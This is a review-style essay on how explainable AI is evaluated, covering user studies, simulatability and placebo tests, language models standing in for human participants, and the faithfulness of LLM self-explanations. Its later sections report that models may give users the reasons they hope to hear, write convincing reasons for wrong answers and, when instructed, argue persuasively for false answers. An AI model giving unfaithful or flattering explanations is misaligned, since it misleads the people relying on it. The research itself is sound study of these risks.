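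Guo and colleagues reject the claim that an explanation must be verifiable to help. They argue that an explanation may reveal little about the right answer but still indicate that the model is unreliable, which would prompt a doctor to rely more on information about the patient that the model doesn't have. The second theorem partly supports them. The doctor who reached 0.86 still accepted 40% of the wrong answers, so complementary performance doesn't require conclusive checks.

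The disagreement depends partly on what counts as verification. Fok and Weld say verification comes in degrees, and that showing 90% of the path would probably help too. Their claim is true almost by definition if any evidence for or against an answer counts as verification. If only a conclusive check counts, the claim is too strong in principle, although their list contains no clear experimental counterexample.

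### Good decisions and lucky ones

Researchers often judge people's reliance on a model case by case. The usual standard, according to Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), is that people should accept the model's recommendation if and only if it is correct. The same paper reports that explanations have rarely brought the expected benefits.

Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that it depends on luck. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the model recommends approving both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By this standard, an officer who accepted both relied on the model appropriately in the first case and too much in the second, even though the officer could not have told them apart. Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the paper with Guo and Ustun, made a similar point in a 2023 blog discussion. She added that the standard does not separate misjudging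 how likely the model is to be right from making a poor choice despite judging this well, and that these faults need different remedies.

Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should accept a model's answer when they can expect the model to do better than they would. If a model is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time, an unsure person should accept the model's answer, even if it turns out to be wrong.

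People who rely on a model perfectly can also differ widely in accuracy. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes and are right 80% and 50% of the time. Their model is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them recognise exactly when. Both accept its right answers and do the rest themselves, so Avery reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. The explanations add 2 percentage points to Avery's accuracy and 5 to Blake's, but measuring these gains requires comparing each result with the person's accuracy when working alone.

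People don't always need an explanation of the case to decide well whether to trust a model. Fok and Weld mention experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to get snowy scenes wrong. They can decide this before the camera suggests a setting.

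## Testing explanation methods with people

Most research on explanations involves no users. Estimates of how often researchers test their methods on people vary widely, mainly because they come from reviews of different sets of papers.

### How the count fell below 1%

The best-known estimate of how many explainable AI papers test explanations with people comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for titles and abstracts that contained "XAI" or that put a word such as "explainable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". Leaving out reviews and papers not in English, they found 18,254 papers. They then read the 253 whose title or abstract also had a word like "user" or "human" just before one like "test", "evaluation" or "interview".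 Of these, 128 had a human evaluation (0.7% of the 18,254), 109 did not and 16 were off topic. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, they had expected 30% or 40%.

The true share is probably higher, because the count treats the 18,001 papers that nobody read as untested. The second search also left out the word "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned "a user study with 200 participants" but used none of the listed phrases. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found.

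Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. But some of the 18,254 papers don't need a user study. A paper on computing SHAP values faster, for example, can show that its method is faster by timing it. Suh and colleagues accept that scientists who use explanations to make discoveries may not need a user study either, though they think such papers are a small minority.

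Most reviews of narrower sets give much higher shares:

| Papers counted | Share tested with people |
|---|---|
| 18,254 in Scopus with explainability terms | 0.7% |
| 617 at three machine-learning conferences, 2023–2024 | 11% |
| 312 that introduced a method, 2014–2020 | About 20% |
| 117 on counterfactuals | 31% |
| 25 on reinforcement learning | 32% |
| 23 at a 2017 workshop | 0% |

The 11% figure is from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They had a language model answer 20 questions about each paper, and its answers matched their own in 22 of 25 spot checks. The next two rows are from reviews by Nauta and colleagues and by Keane and colleagues, and Suh and colleagues cite the figures in the last two rows. Reviewers who cover a narrow set of papers tend to pick ones that propose an explanation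 method, and they look for a user study in the paper itself instead of relying on the abstract.

A paper can count as having tested its explanation method with people on very little evidence. Thirteen of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues examined did not report how many people took part. Some of the 128 asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, or compared its explanation with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors.

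### What studies measure

Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, found 30 different outcome measures in 73 user studies. Only 19 of the studies used an evaluation framework that another study in the set also used, so their results are hard to compare. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, reviewed 65 studies and also found a lack of standard, validated questionnaires.

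Many of the measures fall into four groups. The table shows how a researcher might use each type with loan officers, and how its scores could rise even if the explanations were no good.

| Measure | What the researcher records | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of how much officers liked the explanations | An attractive layout |
| Felt understanding | Ratings of how well officers think they understand the model | Fluent wording |
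| Tested understanding | Officers' predictions of the model's decisions | General knowledge of lending |
| Task success | Share of loans that officers judged correctly | Following an accurate model more often |

The explanation that scores best can differ between these measures. In the 316-person test of the Explanation Navigator, for example, the groups rated the explanations about equally easy to understand but differed greatly in what they had understood.

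### A simulatability test

Researchers often test understanding by measuring simulatability, which is how well people can predict the model's outputs after seeing explanations. A typical test has four steps:

1. The researchers randomly assign people to a group that gets explanations or a control group that doesn't.
2. In training, everyone sees the same cases with the model's outputs. The explanation group also sees an explanation of each output.
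3. In the test, everyone sees new cases without the outputs and predicts what the model's output will be.
4. The researchers compare the two groups' shares of correct predictions. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even if that output is wrong.

Studies need the control group because people can often guess a model's decisions without an explanation. Suppose the decisions match common sense on 16 of 20 test loans. Someone who knows nothing about the model could score 80% by using common sense, so if the explanation group scores 85%, the explanations may have helped with only one loan. The four loans on which the model departs from common sense are the most informative, and an average over all 20 partly hides the results on those four.

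Researchers also have to decide whether to show explanations during the test, since an explanation may reveal the output. An attribution chart would do this if all its bars pointed towards refusal.

For *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues designed a test that people could not solve using common sense or the explanation alone. They showed 200 people irregular curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Every curve in one class had an added peak, and every curve in the other had an added valley, hidden among random bumps of similar size. A heatmap highlighted part of the curve, showing people where to look without revealing the curve's class.

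Each person saw heatmaps with one of four levels of accuracy, measured by how much of the highlighted area covered the added peak or valley. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get half of them right. These are the results for three of the groups:

| Accuracy of heatmap | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern | People who said they understood the AI |
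|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

People shown 85% accurate heatmaps got 62.5% of their predictions right. The difference from the group shown fully accurate heatmaps was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from 15 points worse to 2 points better. Yet 17 of the 51 people shown the 85% accurate heatmaps named the right pattern, three more than in the group shown fully accurate ones.

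The measures also gave conflicting results for some individuals. In the group with perfect heatmaps, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, but only 12 of them could name the pattern. Nine named a wrong one and two named none. These 11 people may have learned to react to the highlighted shape without working out the rule, or they may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words.

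People's ratings were a poor guide to how well they predicted. The five ratings correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, but their average correlations with prediction accuracy across the groups were no higher than 0.24. A researcher who had used only the questionnaire might have taken the ratings' consistency as a sign that they were reliable.

Every group in this study saw heatmaps, so the study can't show whether a 70% accurate heatmap is better than none. Such a heatmap may be useless, or it may do harm by drawing attention to the wrong part of the curve.

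A high simulatability score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. If a method coloured every refused application red and every approved one green, people could predict the outputs perfectly without learning anything about the reasons for them. A high score also doesn't mean that people will make better decisions with the model. A loan officer may know that the model will refuse an applicant but not know whether the applicant would repay.

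### Whether any explanation will satisfy people

Many studies compare a new explanation only with no explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that this test is too easy because almost any explanation satisfies people more than none. They tried to show this with chess puzzles about forks and pins, two kinds of attack. Participants solved up to ten practice puzzles and then up to five test puzzles without help.

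After a wrong move during practice, the program recommended a better one. One group got no explanation. Another got a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous," which sounds like a reason but adds no information. The last group got useful explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

The score for each puzzle was 1 divided by the square root of the product of the number of moves and the number of seconds. Someone who solved a two-move puzzle perfectly in 30 seconds would score 0.129.

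| Explanation | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

In the test, people who had seen useful explanations did significantly better than those who had seen placebos, but not significantly better than those who had seen none. The three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, so the experiment did not support the paper's main claim, although the abstract presents that claim as demonstrated. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

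The results are a better argument against relying on satisfaction surveys. The survey found no difference in satisfaction between the useful explanations and the placebos, even though people learned more from the useful ones. But with only about 30 respondents per group, it could easily have missed a real difference.

Shymanski and colleagues cite a small study by Eiband and others of a nutrition app, in which placebo explanations raised people's trust about as much as real ones. Placebos can also affect performance, as the random highlighting did in the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues analysed.

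### What a sound study would contain

Pičulin and colleagues argue that the poor quality of user studies is holding the field back. They found common faults in the 607 papers, including missing baselines, a lack of placebo explanations, and participants and tasks unlike those in real use. They also criticise studies that other researchers can't reproduce or that don't discuss their limitations.

An invented example shows what baselines and placebos are for. Suppose a bank randomly assigns loan officers to five groups and measures how often they judge applications correctly:

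| What the officers see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The application only | 70% |
| The model's output as well | 76% |
| The output and a placebo explanation | 79% |
| The output and an existing type of explanation | 81% |
| The output and the new explanation | 82% |

The content of the new explanation adds 3 points over the placebo and only 1 point over the existing method. The rest of the 12-point difference between the top and bottom rows comes from the model's output, which accounts for 6 points, and from having any explanation at all, which accounts for 3. A paper that compared only those two rows would report all 12 points as the gain.

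The groups should differ only in what the explanation contains. In the chess experiment, people without explanations also had fewer interruptions, which made the comparison less fair.

Detecting small gains takes many participants. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 per group, which they calculated would give an 80% chance of detecting an 8.6-point difference. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so under the same assumptions, a 3-point difference would take about 410 people per group. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, a 2023 review, found 220 papers with user studies from 2012 to mid-2022.

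Baer and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, which stops researchers from choosing whichever measure turns out well. They also set in advance the largest difference they would count as unimportant. Without such a limit, a finding of no difference may just mean that the study had too few participants.

Participants should be people who would use the explanation, and the study should have them use it for its intended purpose. Suh and colleagues found many papers that recruited students, even though explainable AI systems are often meant for experts such as doctors or pilots. Others tested two or three experts, too few to support a general claim. The outcome to measure depends on the user's intent. If a bank wants applicants to find errors in their files, for example, the study should include files with errors that the bank already knows about.

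### Whether explanations affect real work

Moshkovitz and colleagues think better user studies would solve only part of the problem. They argue that explanations rarely influence real work because researchers keep inventing methods without first deciding what an explanation is for, what properties it needs and how people should use it. Of the 617 papers they reviewed, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve.

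They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 13 had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 10 cited rigorous research behind it.

But 26 of the 34 said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to answer, and that people are sometimes enthusiastic about explanations they have misunderstood. The warning is fair, since the survey measured how useful people felt explanations were, not whether their work improved. Neither the survey nor the review of papers measured how often an explanation changed a decision at work, so Moshkovitz and colleagues rely on earlier research for that.

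In AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), researchers report that popular explanation methods did not improve people's performance on the real uses that motivated the methods.

Explanations have also helped people with specific tasks in several experiments described in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026). In one, by Bhattacharya and others, 70 healthcare professionals edited a model's training data and retrained the model. Those who saw both charts of the data and explanations of the model improved its accuracy more than those who saw only one. In another, by Warren and others, people learned to judge blood alcohol levels. Those taught with counterfactuals got 63.6% of new cases right, compared with 59.0% for a control group.

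These gains are real but limited. The healthcare experiment had no group without explanations, and the gain from counterfactuals was less than 5 points. Neither experiment followed people in their ordinary jobs. But some explanations are part of routine work, such as the notices US lenders must send to applicants they refuse, so "rarely" seems too strong for explanations in general. It may be accurate for many of the new methods researchers propose.

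Moshkovitz and colleagues want the field to put less effort into new methods until it has clearer goals. Deep learning succeeded by trying things first and developing theory later, but they argue that its researchers could see accuracy rising on shared tests, whereas nothing comparable shows whether explanations are improving. This is also a good argument for user studies, which could provide such a measure.

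In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman complains that dozens of position papers have criticised the field without making clear how researchers would know they had fixed the problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues' checklist partly answers this by requiring a precise goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a specific real use, and an evaluation with users in that setting.

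### Language models as participants

A disability researcher told Suh's team that developers sometimes test tools for blind people on blindfolded sighted people. Researchers who study explanations have started to use a cheaper substitute, language models asked to answer as participants would. In an early test, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) reproduced most of the conclusions of one human study with seven language models.

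Kenny and colleagues tried this with 14 models and adapted versions of five human studies, including the two on retraining and blood alcohol. The average rank correlation between how people and models ranked the explanations was 0.65. The correlation was highest for film recommendations, at 0.76, and lowest for advice to refused loan applicants, at 0.51.

Three of the five studies had only three conditions to rank. A random order of three would match the human order exactly one time in six and correlate positively with it half the time, so a positive result from one model is weak evidence. The blood-alcohol study is more convincing, because eight of the 14 models matched the human order exactly, and chance alone would produce about two. But models trained on similar data may make the same errors, so the 14 results aren't independent tests.

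The loan result may overstate the agreement between models and people. Kenny and colleagues counted a model as agreeing with people if it was less willing to follow advice that required bigger changes. But beyond the very smallest changes, size made no difference to how willing Tominaga and colleagues' car-loan applicants were. A model that became steadily less willing as the changes grew would score well without behaving much like those applicants.

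Kenny and colleagues explain why a model might rank explanations correctly even if its scores are far from people's. Suppose people score 64% with one explanation and 59% with another. If a model scores 20 points too high with the first and 17 too high with the second, it gets 84% and 76%, and the order is the same. If its errors are 20 and 26 points, it gets 84% and 85%, and the order reverses. The order stays the same whenever the errors differ by less than the gap between the human scores. Models standing in for people are therefore most reliable for large differences, which a small human study could also detect, and least reliable for deciding whether a new method is slightly better than an existing one.

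The size of an effect is harder to simulate than the order of the groups compared. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that simulated survey respondents exaggerated the differences between groups of people by a factor of two to four. A researcher who used such an estimate to plan a human study would recruit far too few participants.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared how models and people decided, after reading the start of an AI's answer, whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When an answer about college maths sounded confident, people relied on it 90% of the time. One model did so 10% of the time. Another did so 95% of the time, but it also relied on hesitant maths answers 83% of the time, compared with 15% for people.

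In a separate test with mostly larger models, the best model's reliance rates were still off by 22.5 points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects, such as maths and law, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have been off by only 4.6. Wang and Hu used open models well behind the best available in 2026, and the answers varied in how confident they sounded, not in how the AI explained them. Newer models may do better, but Kenny and colleagues' results suggest that progress is uneven. Two recent Claude models ranked the explanations perfectly in the blood-alcohol study but mostly backwards in the retraining study.

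Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that models' answers diverged from people's when small changes in wording greatly altered a question's meaning. They recommend checking models against people for every new use. This removes much of the saving for a single experiment, since a researcher who has run the human study already has the answer. Models could still be useful to someone with 40 versions of an explanation, who could test a few on people, check that the models rank those few the same way, and use the models to choose which others to test on people next.

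## Explanations that language models write about themselves

Researchers call the reasons a language model writes for its own output "self-explanations". If a bank asks a language model why it refused a loan application, for example, the model might write that the applicant had made two late payments. If the applicant then asks why a neighbour got a loan, or what to do before reapplying, the model will answer those questions too. Self-explanations suit people who don't know which explanation method would answer their question, since the model can respond to almost any wording. But a relevant and sensible answer about the model's decision may still be false.

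### More text from the same model

SHAP and similar methods explain a case by observing how the model behaves on many versions of it, though their output may still mislead people. A language model writes a self-explanation one word after another, like any other text, without making such observations. *Towards Transparent AI* reflects this difference by classifying self-explanations as obtained through the prompt and attributions as obtained by analysing the model afterwards. If a chatbot runs SHAP on request, the explanation counts as an attribution, even if a language model words the reply.

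In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give several reasons to doubt that self-explanations are faithful. A language model has no access to the process that produced its output, so it can't check why it refused a loan. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. And models tend to agree with their users, so they may give the reasons a user hopes to hear. A given self-explanation may still be correct. If late payments led the model to refuse the loan, they may also lead it to mention late payments in its explanation, without any introspection.

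It also matters whether the model writes its reasons before or after the answer. Text that works towards an answer, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, can affect the answer because the model takes it into account as it continues writing. The model might still have given the same answer without it. Reasons written afterwards can't have affected the answer, but they may still describe its causes correctly.

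Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the trace. Users therefore often see neither the trace itself nor reasons written afterwards. Even if the trace was faithful, a summary can leave out the step that mattered.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

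Language models write fluent explanations for both wrong and right answers. Showing people a model's predictions with its own explanations is the most direct way to measure how much this misleads them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict whether people earned more than a certain income or whether students would pass a course. It was right about 70% of the time. They asked it to make each prediction first and then explain it in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

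The 320 participants made 20 decisions each, and some saw only the predictions. People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but no style of explanation made their decisions more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which may explain why accuracy did not improve. The extremely persuasive explanations did not significantly increase reliance, perhaps because people found their exaggerated language unconvincing.

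Palod and colleagues tested reasons for answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems. They recruited high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems. Each of the 125 participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
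| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Reasons for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Reasons for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

The abstract says only reasons for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But by these figures, reasoning traces helped just as much, because people who saw them accepted more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. The paper also says traces and one-sided reasons increased false trust, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no reasons. With only 25 people in each group, the differences in how many wrong answers people accepted could easily be due to chance.

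In 83% of cases, people said that the one-sided reasons helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for traces. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those reasons, while DeepSeek R1 had produced the answers and traces. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of the answers correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A trace that people find unhelpful may therefore be a useful warning, which a tidier explanation would remove.

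In other experiments, researchers told a language model which answer to support, so the results show how persuasive its reasons can be rather than how persuasive they usually are. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote reasons for and against possible answers to 100 everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People rated how likely each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Supporting reasons raised the ratings of wrong answers by about 0.46 points on average but lowered the ratings of correct answers, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it.

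The ratings without reasons came from an earlier study, so some of these changes may be due to having different raters. Comparing the two kinds of reasons avoids this problem. Wrong answers were rated about 2.8 on average with reasons in favour and 1.9 with reasons against. When both kinds were given, ratings of wrong answers were close to those without reasons, but ratings of correct answers were about 0.7 lower. Showing both sides may therefore make people less gullible but also make them doubt correct answers.

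Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people how much they trusted right and wrong answers accompanied by explanations. When people said they had relied on the explanation, their trust averaged 4.59 out of 7 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. The researchers had designed the explanations to be persuasive and discarded the ones that looked least trustworthy. The result shows a risk from systems set up to mislead, but it is a poor estimate of how people respond to ordinary self-explanations.

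Jones, Wong and colleagues found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) that people may learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only if they find out the right answers. Participants discussed science, logic and probability questions with a language model that had been told which answer to argue for. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a record of accurate advice persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the model with the accurate record persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%. In the first experiment, even people who noticed that the model was often wrong could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

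Participants in the study by Marusich and colleagues also received feedback after every decision, but explanations did not make their decisions more accurate. Feedback can quickly show people that an adviser is always wrong, but it is less useful when the adviser is right 70% of the time and gives similar-sounding reasons for its right and wrong predictions.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

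A self-explanation might still help people understand the model, even if it doesn't help them judge a single answer. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* with a form of simulatability test. They gave a model a yes-or-no question, altered the question, and checked whether judges could predict the model's answer to the new version, first without the explanation and then with it.

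They altered each question in seven ways. For three of them, they simply asked a language model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 3.3) for a new version. The other four made a specific kind of change:

- reversing an assumption: "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" becomes a question about a president in a France without a king
- replacing a word: "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"
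- changing a quantity: "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
- adding facts: a question about whether an animal is a good pet now mentions that it is a large wild tiger

The judges were two language models and 28 volunteers. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the stronger model's by about 0.15. Reasons written after the answer helped slightly more than reasons written before it. The explanations also made the judges less likely to assume the model that wrote them would repeat its original answer, especially when that answer was wrong.

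Some of this improvement may have come from the judges being more willing to guess. Without explanations, the weaker judge's accuracy on the questions with added facts was 0.405, worse than tossing a coin, probably because the judges could decline to predict an answer and doing so lowered their overall accuracy.

The volunteers, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, improved much less:

| How the question was altered | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
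|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity changed | 82% | 84% |
| Facts added | 76% | 82% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain was about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. The experiment had no group that made its predictions twice without seeing explanations, so this small gain could have come from taking a second look. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The paper concludes that explanations helped both people and models, but the clearest effect on people was higher confidence.

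The volunteers' comments show that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that the model also applied to the new question. One volunteer read that programmes in US schools provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict the model's answer to a question about who is guaranteed lunch. Another read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly predicted that the model would call police work dangerous. That comparison seemed relevant but did not determine the model's next answer.

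The language-model judges agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A researcher who tested the explanations only on models would have greatly overestimated how much they helped people.

### Changing the input to test a stated reason

The usual test of faithfulness is to change whatever the stated reason mentions. If a model's stated reason for refusing a loan is late payments, a tester can delete the late payments and run the model again. If it still refuses, the reason looks unfaithful. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind tests of this kind. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of them holds for language models:

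| Assumption | Problem for language models |
|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | Even one model can give different answers and reasons each time it runs |
| A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar | Removing a comma can change the answer |
| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently | The model may rely on what it learned in training and ignore the input |

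A tester can deal with the first problem by running the model repeatedly. Suppose the model refuses the original application on 80% of runs and the version without late payments on 50%. A single run of each would show a refusal turning into an approval only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time, so it would usually miss the effect. A hundred runs of each would make the effect clear. The tester can also reword the application without changing its meaning. If this alters the refusal rate by 5 points, a 30-point fall after deleting the late payments is good evidence that the late payments mattered.

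The third problem is harder to solve. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that language models may still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses it. They accept that an explanation naming those words could then be unfaithful, but the model may instead have used the words when they were there and relied on other clues when they weren't. The altered text may also look so unnatural that the model declines to answer, in which case the test itself caused the change in output.

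### What a stated reason claims

Even a perfect test requires someone to decide what a reason means. Suppose a model adds up points for late payments and credit use, and refuses anyone with 4 points or more. It gives two refused applicants the same reason, "because of late payments":

| Applicant | Late payments | Credit use | Decision without late payments | Decision with late payments only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
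| First | 5 points | 5 points | Refused | Refused |
| Second | 3 points | 2 points | Approved | Approved |

Late payments were enough to cause the first applicant's refusal but weren't necessary for it, whereas the second applicant's refusal required both late payments and other factors. A test that deletes the late payments would therefore accept them as the reason only for the second applicant, and a test that keeps only the late payments would accept them only for the first.

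Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflicted in the same way over the two loan notices. Shanklin and colleagues add a third criterion, infidelity, which measures how badly the attributions predict changes in the model's score when the input changes. They prove that it can conflict with either of the other two. They also describe eight published criteria in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

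The criteria test different claims, so even with more precise measurement, an evaluator would still have to choose the criterion that fits the explanation's purpose. When a loan is refused, for example, Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, since this shows where the applicant fell short.

Their analysis does not cover free-text reasons, whose claims can be even vaguer. But users can ask a language model to be more specific. If the bank asks whether the model would have approved the application without the late payments, the bank can check the answer by removing them from the application and running the model again.

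### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers should judge self-explanations by their actionability as well as their plausibility and faithfulness. They suggest three uses:

- putting the output of a method such as SHAP into words that non-experts can follow
- giving a decision-maker arguments to weigh, such as the evidence for and against possible diagnoses
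- adding different viewpoints to a discussion, possibly from several models

They describe the benefits of actionability as "downstream of faithfulness" and say "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." Yet they also say decision-makers should treat self-explanations as arguments, whose value doesn't come from showing how the model reached its conclusion. These views are hard to reconcile unless we separate actions that depend on facts about the model from those that depend on facts about the world.

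A refused applicant who waits for old credit inquiries to drop off their file is relying on the explanation's claim about the model. If the model refused them because of their credit use, waiting won't help. A developer who changes the training data because of a stated reason takes the same kind of risk. For these actions, an explanation is actionable only if it is faithful to the model on the point the user acts on. The applicant needs a correct answer about what would happen without the inquiries, which the bank can test directly, rather than a complete account of the model's reasoning.

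A doctor who reads an argument for a diagnosis can check it against the patient's symptoms and order a blood test. If the symptoms and medical facts are right, the argument may be useful even if it played no part in the model's output, so Herrewijnen and colleagues' warning is too strong for this case. But people who can't check an argument may accept wrong answers, as Palod and colleagues' participants often did. Judging the explanation by its actionability therefore avoids the faithfulness problem only if the user verifies the content.

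A written explanation of SHAP's output is accurate only if the attribution is faithful to the model and the text matches the attribution. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend fixed output formats and a verification step to keep the text accurate. Software could check, for example, that the text names the right features and correctly says whether each one raised or lowered the model's output. Such checks wouldn't correct an unfaithful attribution or stop a reader from mistaking an accurate one for advice.

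The proposal suggests experiments but reports none. Researchers could compare decisions made with and without self-explanations, recording accuracy, time, workload and how often people harmfully overrule the model. They could test whether non-experts know when to trust an output, override it or ask for human review. For group discussions, they could measure the variety of arguments and the quality of the decision.

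These measures should count successful actions, not people's willingness to act. Suppose two models each advise 100 people who were refused a loan. Ninety people follow the first model's advice and 30 of them then get a loan, while 60 follow the second model's advice and 45 of them get one. The first model would score higher in a survey of willingness, although the second helped more people.

Researchers could also measure how much faithfulness matters for a particular action. They could build a model that refuses loans for a known reason, then tell some people the true reason and others an equally convincing false one. If the people given the false reason made worse decisions about what to change, the difference would show how much the unfaithful explanation harmed them. If both groups did equally well, the action probably didn't depend on knowing why the model had refused.
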